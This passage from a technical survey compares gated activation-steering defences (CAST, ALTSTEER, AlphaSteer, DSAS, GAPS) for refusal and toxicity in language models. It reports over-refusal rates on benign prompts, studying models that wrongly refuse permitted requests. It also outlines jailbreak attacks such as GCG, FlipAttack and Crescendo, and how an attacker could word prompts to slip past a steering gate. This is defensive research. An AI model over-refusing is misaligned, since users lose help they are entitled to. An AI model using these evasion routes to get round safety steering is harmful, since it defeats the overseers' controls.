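*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports better results on lookalike prompts with a similar gate. The model refused 12% of XSTest's safe prompts, the same as without steering, compared with 86% when steering was always on. However, the gate's detector was trained on the same kind of prompt, so this may be close to the best case.

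### When the gate stays open

CAST checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the gate opens, CAST adds the refusal vector at every token the model then generates. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which ran CAST from the published code, describes the same single check. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes gating each token separately, notes that a triggered gate steers the whole response.

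For a single harmful request this is mostly harmless, since the response should be a short refusal. In a conversation, the effect depends on when the software repeats the check. Lee and colleagues reset the gate after every prompt during their grid search, but they report no multi-turn tests. If a developer left the gate open after one harmful message, Hermes 2 Pro would refuse about nine in ten harmless follow-up questions, judging by the figures for steering every prompt, which are the best guide to this case.

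Steering could also degrade the replies that aren't refusals. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), steering every token of Llama 3.1's answers to ordinary requests raised perplexity from 23.0 to 48.6 and a measure of repeated phrases from 0.01 to 0.12. Those vectors targeted behaviours other than refusal, so the size of the effect may differ for refusal vectors.

Checking again at each turn can also fail if the gate averages activations over the whole conversation. In the toy example, if the harmless and harmful prompts are equally long, a conversation containing both has an average activation of (4, 2.5, −1.5). Its score is 0.40, which is below the threshold, so the gate misses the forgery request because of one harmless question. Scoring only the latest message would avoid this, but it would leave the model open to gradual attacks such as Crescendo.

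### SafeSwitch and ALTSTEER: reading what the model is about to do

CAST checks what kind of prompt the model has received. Two later methods also check for signs of how the model will respond, but they use those signs in nearly opposite ways.

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, call their method SafeSwitch. Small networks read the activations and estimate two probabilities:

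p(unsafe) = p(harmful request) × p(model complies)

SafeSwitch multiplies the probability that a request is harmful by the probability that the model will follow it. If the product exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch adds a "refusal head", a set of trained weights, to the model's last step, which turns activations into words. A request that is 90% likely to be harmful but only 20% likely to be followed scores 0.18, so SafeSwitch doesn't add the head. Because the gate controls extra weights, SafeSwitch is not activation steering in the strict sense.

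In Han and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1, the refusal head alone cut compliance with SORRY-Bench requests from 58.1% to 2.3%, but it also cut the share of safe prompts answered from 73.5% to 36.5%. With the gate, the model complied with 6.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests and answered 62.5% of the safe prompts. Some of that safety depends on the head having learned from refusals to prompts from the same benchmark. When they trained it only on another benchmark's prompts, compliance was 29.6%.

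Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, published in August 2026, open the gate when the model is already inclined to refuse. Their refusal vector contrasts harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it followed, so harmfulness itself largely cancels out. The gate averages the alignment between the prompt's last activation and this vector over all L layers:

s = (1/L) · Σ cos(h_l, v_l)

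The gate opens when the score s is above zero. Because s keeps its sign, an activation that points away from refusal can't open the gate, and zero is a natural threshold, so there is no need to search for one.

ALTSTEER then adds two vectors. One is the refusal vector. The other contrasts refusals that explain themselves and suggest a safe alternative with bare refusals, after the researchers have removed any part that lies along the refusal vector. The strengths change as the model writes token i of at most T = 512:

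λ_refusal = λ₁(1 − √(i/T))

λ_alternative = λ₂(1 + √(i/T))

In Llama 3.1, the refusal strength starts at 1.5 and falls to 0.75 by token 128, while the alternative strength rises from 1.0 to 1.5. The response should therefore open with a refusal and move on to something useful.

Kwon and colleagues compared the two methods on harmful requests from BeaverTails, safe prompts from XSTest, and two maths tests, including MATH500, which contains competition problems.

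| Model | Method | Harmful requests refused | Safe XSTest prompts answered | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | None | 74.9% | 93.6% | 31.8% | 74.6% |
| | SafeSwitch | 88.8% | 78.8% | 34.8% | 73.8% |
| | ALTSTEER | 73.8% | 93.6% | 32.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | None | 81.4% | 96.8% | 47.2% | 82.9% |
| | SafeSwitch | 90.2% | 74.4% | 43.6% | 82.1% |
| | ALTSTEER | 82.1% | 95.2% | 48.0% | 83.2% |

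ALTSTEER causes almost no over-refusal and leaves maths accuracy intact in these two models. It also adds almost no refusals of harmful requests, as one would expect of a gate that opens where the model was going to refuse anyway. Only SafeSwitch makes these models refuse noticeably more harmful requests, but it lowers their XSTest scores by 15 to 22 points. In a smaller check on Mistral, ALTSTEER raised refusals of harmful JailbreakBench requests from 42% to 51%, but MATH500 accuracy fell from 9.8% to 7.4%.

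ALTSTEER improves the refusals themselves. Across four harmful test sets, the share of Llama 3.1's responses that offered an explanation or alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%. But the share of those responses that leaked harmful information also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Together, these figures mean that such leaks rose from about 2% to 13% of all responses. This is a serious drawback for a safety method, and Kwon and colleagues give it less weight than it deserves. Asking the model to rewrite its bare refusals produced at least as many refusals with alternatives on every test set, although it needed an average of 1.6 model calls per prompt.

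### The harmful prompts ALTSTEER misses

The gate fails to turn on steering for 23.5% of harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 and 19.4% in Qwen2.5. The model is least likely to refuse these prompts, so they are probably where steering is most needed.

Kwon and colleagues accept that their gate misses some harmful prompts in order to avoid false alarms. Their published precision and recall imply that the gate opens on about 2% of benign prompts in Llama 3.1. Reading only the last layer would catch 88.8% of harmful prompts instead of 76.5%, but false alarms would rise to about 9%. Lowering the threshold to −0.1 would catch 96.7%, but more than a third of the prompts that opened the gate would be benign. Reading a single middle layer worked tolerably in Llama 3.1, but in Qwen2.5 the gate opened on every prompt.

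They also ran a small test on conversations, which Lee and colleagues had not done. Before each of 200 harmful requests, they placed a harmless question on the same topic and the model's answer to it. The gate opened on 89.5% of the requests, compared with 93.0% without the earlier exchange, so one harmless turn had little effect on detection. They didn't test a harmful request followed by an ordinary question, which would show whether the gate closes again.

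## AlphaSteer: a learned correction that vanishes on benign prompts

CAST and ALTSTEER apply their vectors at full strength to every prompt past a threshold, whether it is borderline or a blatant attack, and not at all to the rest. In *AlphaSteer*, first published in June 2025, Sheng, Shen and colleagues replace the threshold with a correction that is computed from each activation and designed to be close to zero on ordinary prompts. In their own tests, steered models refused more than 90% of jailbreaks with hardly any loss on other prompts, but other groups have since measured larger losses.

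### The edit and its two requirements

The edit is

h′ = h + λΔh

where λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix, a square grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Each steered layer has its own Δ, which should satisfy

Δh ≈ 0 for benign prompts

Δh ≈ r for malicious prompts

The refusal direction r, like ALTSTEER's, comes from contrasting harmful prompts that the model refused with ones that it followed. Sheng and colleagues computed it from the last-token activations of 720 prompts.

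To meet the benign requirement, they put the activations of many benign prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix H_b. The null space of H_b is the set of directions x along which none of these activations has any component:

xᵀH_b = 0

If Δ responds only to the part of an activation that lies in the null space, it returns zero for every prompt in the sample.

With thousands of prompts, H_b is unwieldy, so they work with C = H_b H_bᵀ, the covariance of the benign activations without subtracting their mean. Its size depends only on the length of an activation, and it has the same null space, because for any direction x

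xᵀCx = |H_bᵀx|²

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared components of the benign activations along x, so it is zero only if every component is zero.

The next step splits C into perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors), each with an eigenvalue that measures how much benign activation lies along it. Collecting the directions with eigenvalue zero as the columns of a matrix Û gives the projection

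P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying an activation by P keeps the part in the null space and removes the rest, so Ph = 0 for the activation h of every benign prompt in the sample. If Δ = WP, the correction Δh is therefore also zero for these prompts, whatever W is.

That leaves W free to meet the malicious requirement. Let H_m hold the activations of malicious prompts, and let R hold a copy of r for each of them. The best W minimises

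|WPH_m − R|² + γ|WP|²

The first term penalises any gap between the correction and r. The second keeps the matrix small, to avoid overfitting, and γ (10 in the experiments) sets its weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives a formula for the answer, so there is no gradual training:

W = R H_mᵀ P (P H_m H_mᵀ P + γP)⁺

The ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which is used when a matrix has no ordinary inverse. Sheng and colleagues fitted the correction for Llama 3.1 in 90 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for fine-tuning the model to refuse.

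### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation has two coordinates and three benign prompts give (2, 0), (−1, 0) and (3, 0). Then C has an eigenvalue of 14 along (1, 0) and 0 along (0, 1), so P keeps only the second coordinate. P projects a malicious prompt's activation from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which the fit maps to r if we ignore γ.

| Prompt | h | Correction at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign | (1, 0) | 0 |
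| Malicious | (1, 1) | r |
| Unusual benign | (1, 0.2) | 0.2r |
| Disguised malicious | (1, 0.3) | 0.3r |

The unusual benign prompt gets a fifth of the refusal direction because it has a small component that none of the benign examples had. The disguised attack gets only slightly more. Raising λ strengthens both corrections by the same factor, so it can't separate the two prompts.

With γ = 10, fitting to one malicious example would give a correction of only r/11, while fitting to 2,000 identical examples would give 99.5% of r. The real experiment used 2,000 malicious prompts, so the penalty matters little at that scale.

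The example also shows something that the matrix notation hides. Every column of R is the same vector r, so the formula for W always produces a matrix that can be written as r times a row of weights w. The edit then simplifies to

h′ = h + λ(w · h)r

AlphaSteer therefore always steers along r and learns how far to steer. The weighted sum w · h works as a gradual gate, near 0 on benign prompts and near 1 on malicious ones. It can also be negative, which would push the model away from refusing. The published compute analysis assumes a full matrix multiplication at each steered layer, but this form needs only a weighted sum and a vector addition, about as much computation as CAST.

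### Treating small eigenvalues as zero

Real activations don't line up this neatly. If the third benign prompt were (3, 0.1) instead of (3, 0), the eigenvalues would be about 14 and 0.004, and the null space would contain only the zero vector. Sheng and colleagues had about 14,000 benign prompts and only 4,096 numbers per activation in Llama 3.1, so an exact null space is unlikely there too.

AlphaSteer therefore treats the smallest 60% of eigenvalues as zero. This is reasonable because the eigenvalues drop steeply, but it makes the correction on benign prompts small rather than exactly zero, even for the prompts used in the fit. Results on Llama 3.1 show that this percentage is another setting that trades safety against capability.

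| Share treated as zero | Jailbreaks refused | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.9% | 92.8% | 81% |
| 30% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 80% |
| 60% | 92.7% | 91.2% | 84% |
| 90% | 97.9% | 88.4% | 78% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 78.0% | 33% |

Any value between 30% and 60% works well. At 99%, the method protects only the few dozen directions that benign prompts use most, and the maths score falls by more than half.

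### Results on three models

Most of the benign sample came from Alpaca, with 4,000 prompts from CoCoNot (a collection about when models should decline) and 900 maths problems. The test applied seven jailbreak methods to the same 100 harmful questions. The methods included GCG and PAIR, which O'Brien and colleagues had also used. Sheng and colleagues kept all seven methods out of the training data, although the 2,000 malicious training prompts included 1,000 from another jailbreak collection.

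Surgical, one of the rival methods, uses vector calibration. It removes the parts of the refusal vector associated with needless refusals, then applies the result to every prompt. The always-on baseline adds the original refusal vector, r, to every prompt. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares two answers to each open-ended request, and the unsteered model scores 50 by definition. Several of the printed jailbreak averages don't match the rates for the individual attacks, so the averages here are recomputed from those rates.

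| Model | Steering | Jailbreaks refused | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | None | 49.4% | 92.4% | 50.0 | 45% | 81% |
| | Always on | 100% | 4.0% | 10.4 | 37% | 65% |
| | Surgical | 82.9% | 62.0% | 47.0 | 48% | 80% |
| | CAST | 83.1% | 90.0% | 31.1 | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 92.7% | 91.2% | 48.1 | 46% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | None | 20.6% | 97.2% | 50.0 | 67% | 96% |
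| | Always on | 100% | 71.6% | 4.5 | 2% | 1% |
| | Surgical | 80.3% | 72.0% | 27.8 | 48% | 66% |
| | CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 26.9 | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 48.1 | 65% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | None | 24.7% | 82.0% | 50.0 | 44% | 79% |
| | Always on | 99.4% | 6.0% | 3.5 | 0% | 0% |
| | Surgical | 34.3% | 87.6% | 40.2 | 41% | 68% |
| | CAST | 73.0% | 76.4% | 24.7 | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.1% | 79.2% | 48.5 | 43% | 79% |

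AlphaSteer keeps most of the always-on vector's protection and loses at most 3 points on any of the four benign tests. The maths tests had only 100 questions each, so they can't rule out a loss of several points. AlphaSteer's weakest result was against Cipher, an attack that encodes the request. It raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate on these prompts from 0% to 63%.

Surgical did badly on XSTest in two models, probably because it still steers every prompt, even with a cleaner vector. It led Gemma 2 to answer more safe prompts than before but stopped few attacks. Surgical is meant to reduce false refusals, so a jailbreak test may understate its usefulness.

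The jailbreak scoring has a flaw that favors some competing methods over AlphaSteer. GPT-4o had to label each response as either a rejection or a successful jailbreak, with no category for nonsense. In one published example, the always-on vector produced garbled text in reply to an encoded request, so its perfect scores may include nonsense counted as rejections. AlphaSteer's published examples are short, clear refusals.

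Sheng and colleagues also compared AlphaSteer with fine-tuning Llama 3.1 to refuse malicious prompts. The fine-tuned model refused 68.6% of the jailbreaks, and its AlpacaEval score fell to 31.4. The training data seems to have included no ordinary requests for the model to answer. Stickland and colleagues included such requests in their DPO training, and their model lost little quality, so this comparison probably understates what fine-tuning can do.

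### Raising the strength

A sweep on Llama 3.1 tested more attacks, including FlipAttack, which reverses characters or words in the request. The table lists the share of prompts refused under the AdvPrompter attack and two character-reversing versions of FlipAttack.

| λ | AdvPrompter | FlipAttack (FCS) | FlipAttack (FCW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 2% | 0% |
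| 0.45 | 100% | 49% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 99% | 84% |

A developer who tuned λ on AdvPrompter alone might stop at 0.3 and have no protection against either version of FlipAttack. Even at the default of 0.5, the defence against FCW depends on the last small increase in λ. The refusal rate rises so steeply there that it suggests a slightly better disguise could lower it again.

Sheng and colleagues plot Llama 3.1's scores on benign prompts over a similar range of strengths. The scores stay nearly level with AlphaSteer but fall with Surgical and the always-on vector. AlphaSteer's curve fits the formula, since a benign prompt with w · h near zero gets almost no correction at any of these strengths.

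### Why CAST failed on maths

CAST scores zero on both maths tests, partly because its gate classes most maths questions as harmful. Sheng and colleagues attribute this misclassification to CAST's reliance on a hand-designed rule.

Kwon and colleagues later found nearly the same collapse, with GSM8K accuracy under CAST falling from 74.6% to 0.4% in Llama 3.1 and from 82.9% to 1.1% in Qwen2.5. For Llama 3.1, a search had selected layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25 for the gate, and these settings separated the calibration prompts well.

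The calibration compared harmful prompts only with Alpaca instructions. The threshold also classifies every other kind of text, but the search did not check which side maths problems fall on. Oddly, XSTest prompts mostly stayed on the safe side, even though they mention killing and weapons. The score may partly reflect length, since XSTest prompts are short sentences, like many Alpaca instructions, and maths problems are longer.

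The gate alone can't explain CAST's zero accuracy on GSM8K in Llama 3.1. The always-on refusal vector left accuracy at 65%, so CAST's edit must also have ruined the answers once the gate opened.

CAST doesn't always fail this way. When Canesse and colleagues calibrated it on different harmful prompts, it barely changed Llama 3.1's score on MMLU, which includes maths subjects. The failure can also occur without a hard threshold. Kwon and colleagues also tested AdaSteer, which continuously adjusts the strengths of two vectors to suit each prompt, and it reduced Qwen2.5's GSM8K accuracy to 7.4%.

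AlphaSteer had an advantage here because its benign sample included maths problems. But when Sheng and colleagues removed these problems, GSM8K accuracy stayed at 84% in Llama 3.1 and fell only from 95% to 91% in Qwen2.5 and from 79% to 78% in Gemma 2. The other benign prompts apparently covered most of the activation directions that maths problems produce.

### How far "principled" goes

Sheng and colleagues call their method principled and theoretically grounded, and call rival methods "heuristic". The algebra is sound, but it covers only activations like those in the benign sample. Their choice of which layers to steer is also as heuristic as a threshold, since they made it by looking at plots of how well the size of the correction separated benign from malicious prompts.

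One of their own experiments shows the gap between the guarantee and the result. They refitted Llama 3.1 with fewer benign prompts:

| Benign prompts | Safe XSTest prompts answered | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 91.2% | 46% | 84% |
| 3,000 | 58% | 37% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 31% | 46% |

A thousand activations can span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, so at least 3,096 directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero. If the 60% setting stayed the same, the method needs only 2,458 of these directions, so the correction was exactly zero on all 1,000 benign training prompts. Yet this version did the most damage to benign tests. Protection for a new prompt depends on how well the sample covers the variety of benign text.

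Sheng and colleagues measure this coverage as the share of an activation's squared length that lies in the protected directions. For Llama 3.1, the average ranged from 0.959 to 0.993 across layers. Yet the unusual benign prompt at (1, 0.2) has a coverage of 0.96 and still receives a fifth of r. In a real model, the uncovered part can point in thousands of directions, and it causes harm only if it lies along w. This is probably why maths scores held up even though removing the maths problems lowered coverage from 0.97 to 0.92. Average coverage is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular prompt is safe from the correction.

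Replacing the linear fit with a small neural network made the gate more flexible but worsened its results. Llama 3.1 refused about as many jailbreaks but answered only 63.6% of safe XSTest prompts. AlphaSteer suggests overfitting as a possible cause.

### Tests by other groups

Canesse and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on the same kind of prompts as CAST: harmful requests and benign requests that resemble them. Each table cell gives the result without steering, then with AlphaSteer.

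| Model | Harmful requests refused | Benign neighbours answered | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 40.1% / 92.5% | 98.6% / 94.2% | −4.9 |
| Mistral (7B) | 32.2% / 73.2% | 99.2% / 95.8% | −10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 31.2% / 87.7% | 97.1% / 73.8% | −2.5 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 18.2% / 65.8% | 98.8% / 94.8% | −10.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout (109B) | 18.0% / 79.7% | 98.6% / 74.8% | Not reported |

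In the four smaller models, AlphaSteer refused more harmful requests than CAST and also answered more of the benign neighbours, which supports the idea of a gradual gate. But with Llama 3.1 it refused about a quarter of the neighbours, a much worse result than expected from its XSTest score. Most of those refusals were on prompts that kept the structure of a harmful request but had a harmless aim, and few were on prompts that only reused the request's alarming words.

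The MMLU losses are more surprising, since a method that leaves benign activations unchanged shouldn't lower the score by 10 points. They occurred possibly because the benign sample in this test contained only Alpaca and CoCoNot prompts, which look little like multiple-choice exams. Some of the harmful requests were multiple choice, so the fit may have linked that format to refusal. Sheng and colleagues didn't test their method on a multiple-choice benchmark.

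*LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares AlphaSteer with the paper's own method on 12 models. AlphaSteer kept an average of 94.5% of the models' performance on six tests of language and maths. Refusals on OR-Bench, a set of prompts meant to be harmless but likely to provoke refusals, rose in eight models and fell in four. In Llama 3.1, refusals rose from 48.2% to 61.9% on OR-Bench and from 16.6% to 27.1% on the safe XSTest prompts. Zhang and colleagues caution that by some standards nearly half of OR-Bench is harmful, so some of those refusals may be defensible.

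AlphaSteer made the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 less safe, raising the share of plainly harmful AdvBench requests that the model answered from 1% to 34%. A negative w · h would have this effect, but nobody has checked whether that was the cause. Poor settings could also explain it, because Zhang and colleagues borrowed settings from similar models where the original work gave none.

*TERM* (2026) reports that its own defence refuses 1.2% of safe XSTest prompts in Llama 3.1, against 8.8% for AlphaSteer. But its AlphaSteer figures match the original ones for all three models, so they don't appear to come from a new run or add new evidence. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* uses AlphaSteer as a baseline for reducing toxicity and finds that it does especially badly on Qwen2.5.

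### Attackers who know the method, and longer conversations

Because the seven jailbreak methods weren't aimed at AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues also ran GCG directly against the steered Llama 3.1 for 200 steps. The model refused 95.5% of the resulting prompts with AlphaSteer, 79.5% with the always-on vector and 57.5% without steering. With the always-on vector, it had refused every GCG prompt in the ordinary test, so tests using attacks that weren't optimized against a defence can overstate its strength.

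They suggest that AlphaSteer held up better because its changing correction gives the attacker a more complex geometry to overcome. That explanation is doubtful, because the correction at each layer is still a multiple of r, scaled by a simple weighted sum. The search tried to make the model begin a harmful answer and ran for 200 steps, which is short. An attacker who knows w could also search for wording that keeps w · h close to zero, as in the disguised prompt at (1, 0.3).

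Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer only on single prompts. Because its correction is computed from the current activation, it could in principle fade when a conversation moves from a harmful request to an ordinary one. CAST can do this only by repeating its check. But AlphaSteer's benign sample contains only activations from the end of isolated prompts. Activations late in a long conversation may have components that the sample lacks, and any that lie along w would bring back some of the refusal direction on harmless messages.

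## Dynamic scaling and GAPS: gates for single tokens and neurons

CAST decides once per prompt whether to steer, and if its gate opens, it adds the whole vector at every token. But an abusive reply may contain only two or three offensive words, and editing the other tokens risks side effects without making the reply less abusive. The vector is also dense, meaning it shifts all the thousands of numbers in an activation, whether or not they carry information about abuse.

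Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), from December 2025, sets the steering strength separately for each token. GAPS, from September 2026, also selects which neurons (individual numbers in the activation) to change. The experiments on both methods mostly concern toxicity (insults, obscenity and other offensive language), not refusal of dangerous requests.

### MERA: steering only as far as a threshold

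An earlier method, mechanistic error reduction with abstention (MERA), already varied the strength by token. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, train a linear probe w whose score w · h predicts how wrong the model's answer will be. They then make the smallest edit that brings the score down to a threshold c:

h′ = h − ((w · h − c) / |w|²) w, if w · h > c

If the score is at or below c, the edit leaves the activation unchanged. Suppose w = (2, 1) and c = 3. An activation of (3, 2) scores 8, so the edit subtracts w once and gives (1, 1), which scores 3. An activation of (1, 0) scores 2 and needs no edit.

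Hedström and colleagues choose c on a separate calibration set and steer only if accuracy rises by more than √(ln(2K/δ) / 2N), where K is the number of candidate thresholds, N is the number of calibration questions and δ is the accepted risk of error. With 10 candidates, 500 questions and their δ of 1%, the required gain is 8.7 percentage points, which a useful steering vector could easily fail to reach.

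The guarantee needs questions with known answers. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) points out that MERA doesn't directly address open-ended text, which is where toxicity matters.

### How DSAS sets the strength

In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, a team from Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona separates the question of when to steer from the choice of edit. For an added vector, their rule is

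h′ = h + λ g(h) v

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ · h + b))

Here λ is the overall steering strength, and g is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the activation comes from toxic text. If θ · h + b is −3, 0 or 3, then g is about 0.05, 0.5 or 0.95. Since g never reaches 0, the edit can become very small but never disappears. Each steered layer has its own θ and b.

Training the gate takes very little data:

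1. Collect 32 toxic sentences and 32 non-toxic control sentences.
2. At each layer, average the activations over all the tokens of each sentence, and compress each average to five numbers.
3. Fit a classifier that separates the toxic averages from the control averages.

Another 32 non-toxic sentences serve as the target for building the steering vector. Keeping controls and targets separate matters when the target is narrow. If the target were a set of refusals, for example, the controls should still be ordinary text, because the gate must leave ordinary text unchanged.

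The team trained on sentence averages because individual tokens had no labels, but the gate classifies one token at a time when the model runs. Tokens classified as toxic lie further from non-toxic tokens than toxic sentence averages lie from non-toxic ones (2.84 times as far in Gemma 2). A steering strength that suits averages is therefore too weak for tokens, so the team had to use a λ above 1.

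They tested whether the gate finds the right tokens using 2,000 online posts in which people had marked the offensive passages. Given one marked and one unmarked token from the same post, the gate scored the marked one higher 70% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. That is well above chance, but many harmless tokens still get more steering than offensive ones.

### DSAS against CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer

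The table gives the toxicity score, in percent, of the models' continuations of prompts written to provoke toxic text. At every setting shown, Wikipedia perplexity is at most 5% higher than the unsteered model's, and MMLU accuracy is at most 3% lower, both in relative terms. LinEAS is an edit trained jointly across all layers.

| Method | Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
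| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| Difference in means | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| Difference in means, DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| Classifier direction | 16.50 | 6.97 | 18.76 |
| Classifier direction, DSAS | 11.79 | 3.17 | 13.84 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |
| LinEAS, DSAS | 3.98 | 2.26 | 12.80 |
| MERA | 13.23 | 4.61 | 15.28 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42 | 6.89 | 16.32 |

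DSAS lowers toxicity by 18% to 65% in all nine combinations of edit and model. This is good evidence for the gate, since each comparison holds the kind of edit fixed. Generation is only 2% to 6% slower than with an ungated vector.

The comparison with other methods is less clear, because the choice of edit matters about as much as the gate. In Gemma 2, the difference-in-means vector without a gate does slightly better than MERA and much better than CAST and AlphaSteer. MERA steers along a classifier direction, so the fair comparison is with DSAS on the same kind of direction. There, DSAS does better by 1.44 points in all three models, though the identical margin is presumably a coincidence.

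CAST did badly in Gemma 2 because its gate rarely opened. In the larger Qwen model, it beat two of the three DSAS versions without lowering the MMLU score. Only the DSAS version that used the difference-in-means vector did better than CAST there.

AlphaSteer seems to have been trained on only the same few dozen sentences, while its original version used about 14,000 benign prompts and performed much worse with 1,000. The team attributes AlphaSteer's weaker result to its large number of parameters. But when the target is a single vector, AlphaSteer's matrix reduces to one row of weights per layer, so a shortage of benign examples is the more likely explanation. The result shows only that DSAS is better when data is scarce.

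DSAS also does no extra harm when its gate is useless, although it loses the benefit of gating. When the team added heavy noise to the training activations, the classifier's output settled around 0.5 everywhere, which amounts to ungated steering at half strength.

### The two gates in GAPS

Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, keep a token gate such as CAST or DSAS and add two yes-or-no decisions for each neuron d:

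h′_d = h_d + α g(h) · s_d · m_d(h_d) · v_d

The separability gate s_d is fixed in advance. It asks whether the neuron distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text at all. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the neuron's value on a random toxic example exceeds its value on a random non-toxic one. An uninformative neuron has an AUROC of 0.5, give or take sampling error. With n examples of each kind, the standard deviation of that error is

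σ₀ = √((2n + 1) / (12n²))

The gate keeps a neuron only if its AUROC is more than 7σ₀ away from 0.5, in either direction.

The posterior gate m_d makes a new decision at every token. Fereidouni and colleagues fit one bell curve to the neuron's values on toxic text and another to its values on non-toxic text. They steer the neuron only if its current value x is more likely under the toxic curve:

p(toxic | x) = N_toxic(x) / (N_toxic(x) + N_non-toxic(x)) > ½

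Suppose a neuron averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on non-toxic text, with a standard deviation of 1 on both.

| Current value | Toxic curve | Non-toxic curve | p(toxic) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 73% | Steer |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 27% | Leave alone |

The steering vector's entry for this neuron is 0 − 2 = −2. With α = 0.5 and a token gate of 0.8, the neuron's activation falls by 0.8, from 1.5 to 0.7.

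The formula treats toxic and non-toxic text as equally common. If only 5% of text were toxic, the cut-off in this example would move from 1 to about 2.5, above the toxic average. Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who expects mostly harmless use could set the gate to intervene less often, but they don't test this.

GAPS can also push a neuron away from the non-toxic average when the toxic and non-toxic values have unequal spreads. If the toxic values had a standard deviation of 2, a value of −3 would be more likely under the toxic curve, only because that curve is wider. GAPS would then push the neuron further down, although it is already well below the non-toxic average. It is unclear how often this happens in real models.

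### From 6.52% to 0.48%

Fereidouni and colleagues sampled ten continuations of each of 500 toxic prompts and used a classifier to label each continuation as toxic or not. The table gives the percentage labelled toxic at the best strength within two limits. Perplexity could rise by at most 5%, as in the DSAS comparison, and the MMLU measure, here the probability the model gives to the correct option, could fall by at most 3%.

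| Gates | Gemma 3 (4B), CAST | Gemma 3 (4B), DSAS | Qwen3 (1.7B), CAST | Qwen3 (1.7B), DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token gate only | 3.70 | 3.52 | 3.56 | 4.06 |
| With separability | 2.78 | 2.06 | 3.20 | 3.18 |
| With range gate | 4.52 | 3.80 | 2.52 | 2.60 |
| With posterior | 3.06 | 1.26 | 2.16 | 1.86 |
| With both GAPS gates | 2.14 | 0.48 | 2.12 | 2.32 |

Without steering, 326 of Gemma 3's 5,000 continuations (6.52%) were toxic. DSAS alone reduced the number to 176, and adding GAPS reduced it to 24. The gain was smaller in Qwen3, where the posterior gate did better without the separability gate, although the 0.46-point difference could be noise.

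The 0.48% figure probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. The researchers chose the steering strength from the same results they report, whereas Raj fixed his settings before testing them on new questions. They also chose the multiplier of 7 by trying five values on this same combination of model and task, but that matters less because multipliers from 5 to 9 all gave between 0.40% and 0.70%.

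GAPS also reduced mentions of unwanted topics, such as football or babies. With CAST as the token gate, Gemma 3 mentioned the topic 65% as often as it did unsteered, and adding GAPS lowered this to 49%. In Qwen3, the figure fell only from 67% to 61%.

Fereidouni and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the posterior gate and argue that it detects when a neuron needs correcting. Their main evidence is a comparison with the range gate, which steers a neuron whenever its value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the toxic average. The posterior gate beat the range gate in all eight combinations of model, token gate and task.

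But a range that wide includes nearly every value of a weakly informative neuron, so the range gate hardly reduces the number of neurons steered. Because the posterior gate steers far fewer neurons, the comparison mixes the effect of choosing the right neurons with the effect of steering fewer of them.

The first effect may be weak for many neurons. With 5,000 examples of each kind, as in the toxicity experiment, an AUROC just over 0.54 is enough for a neuron to pass the separability gate. If both curves have the same width, the posterior gate would steer such a neuron on 53% of toxic activations and 47% of non-toxic ones, which is close to chance. Small biases across thousands of neurons may still add up to a useful effect, but the ablation has no random mask of the same size, so it doesn't measure how much they contribute.

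### Steering at random

In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (July 2026), Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues combine the directions of ten SAE features into one vector and add it at each token with probability p. They call this stochastic token steering, and it is also known as Bernoulli sparse steering.

In Llama 3.1 (8B), steering half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. For Gemma 2 (2B), the table shows the drop in the classifier's toxicity score and, in a second task, the rise in the probability that the text expresses fear. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

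| p | Drop in toxicity | Rise in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

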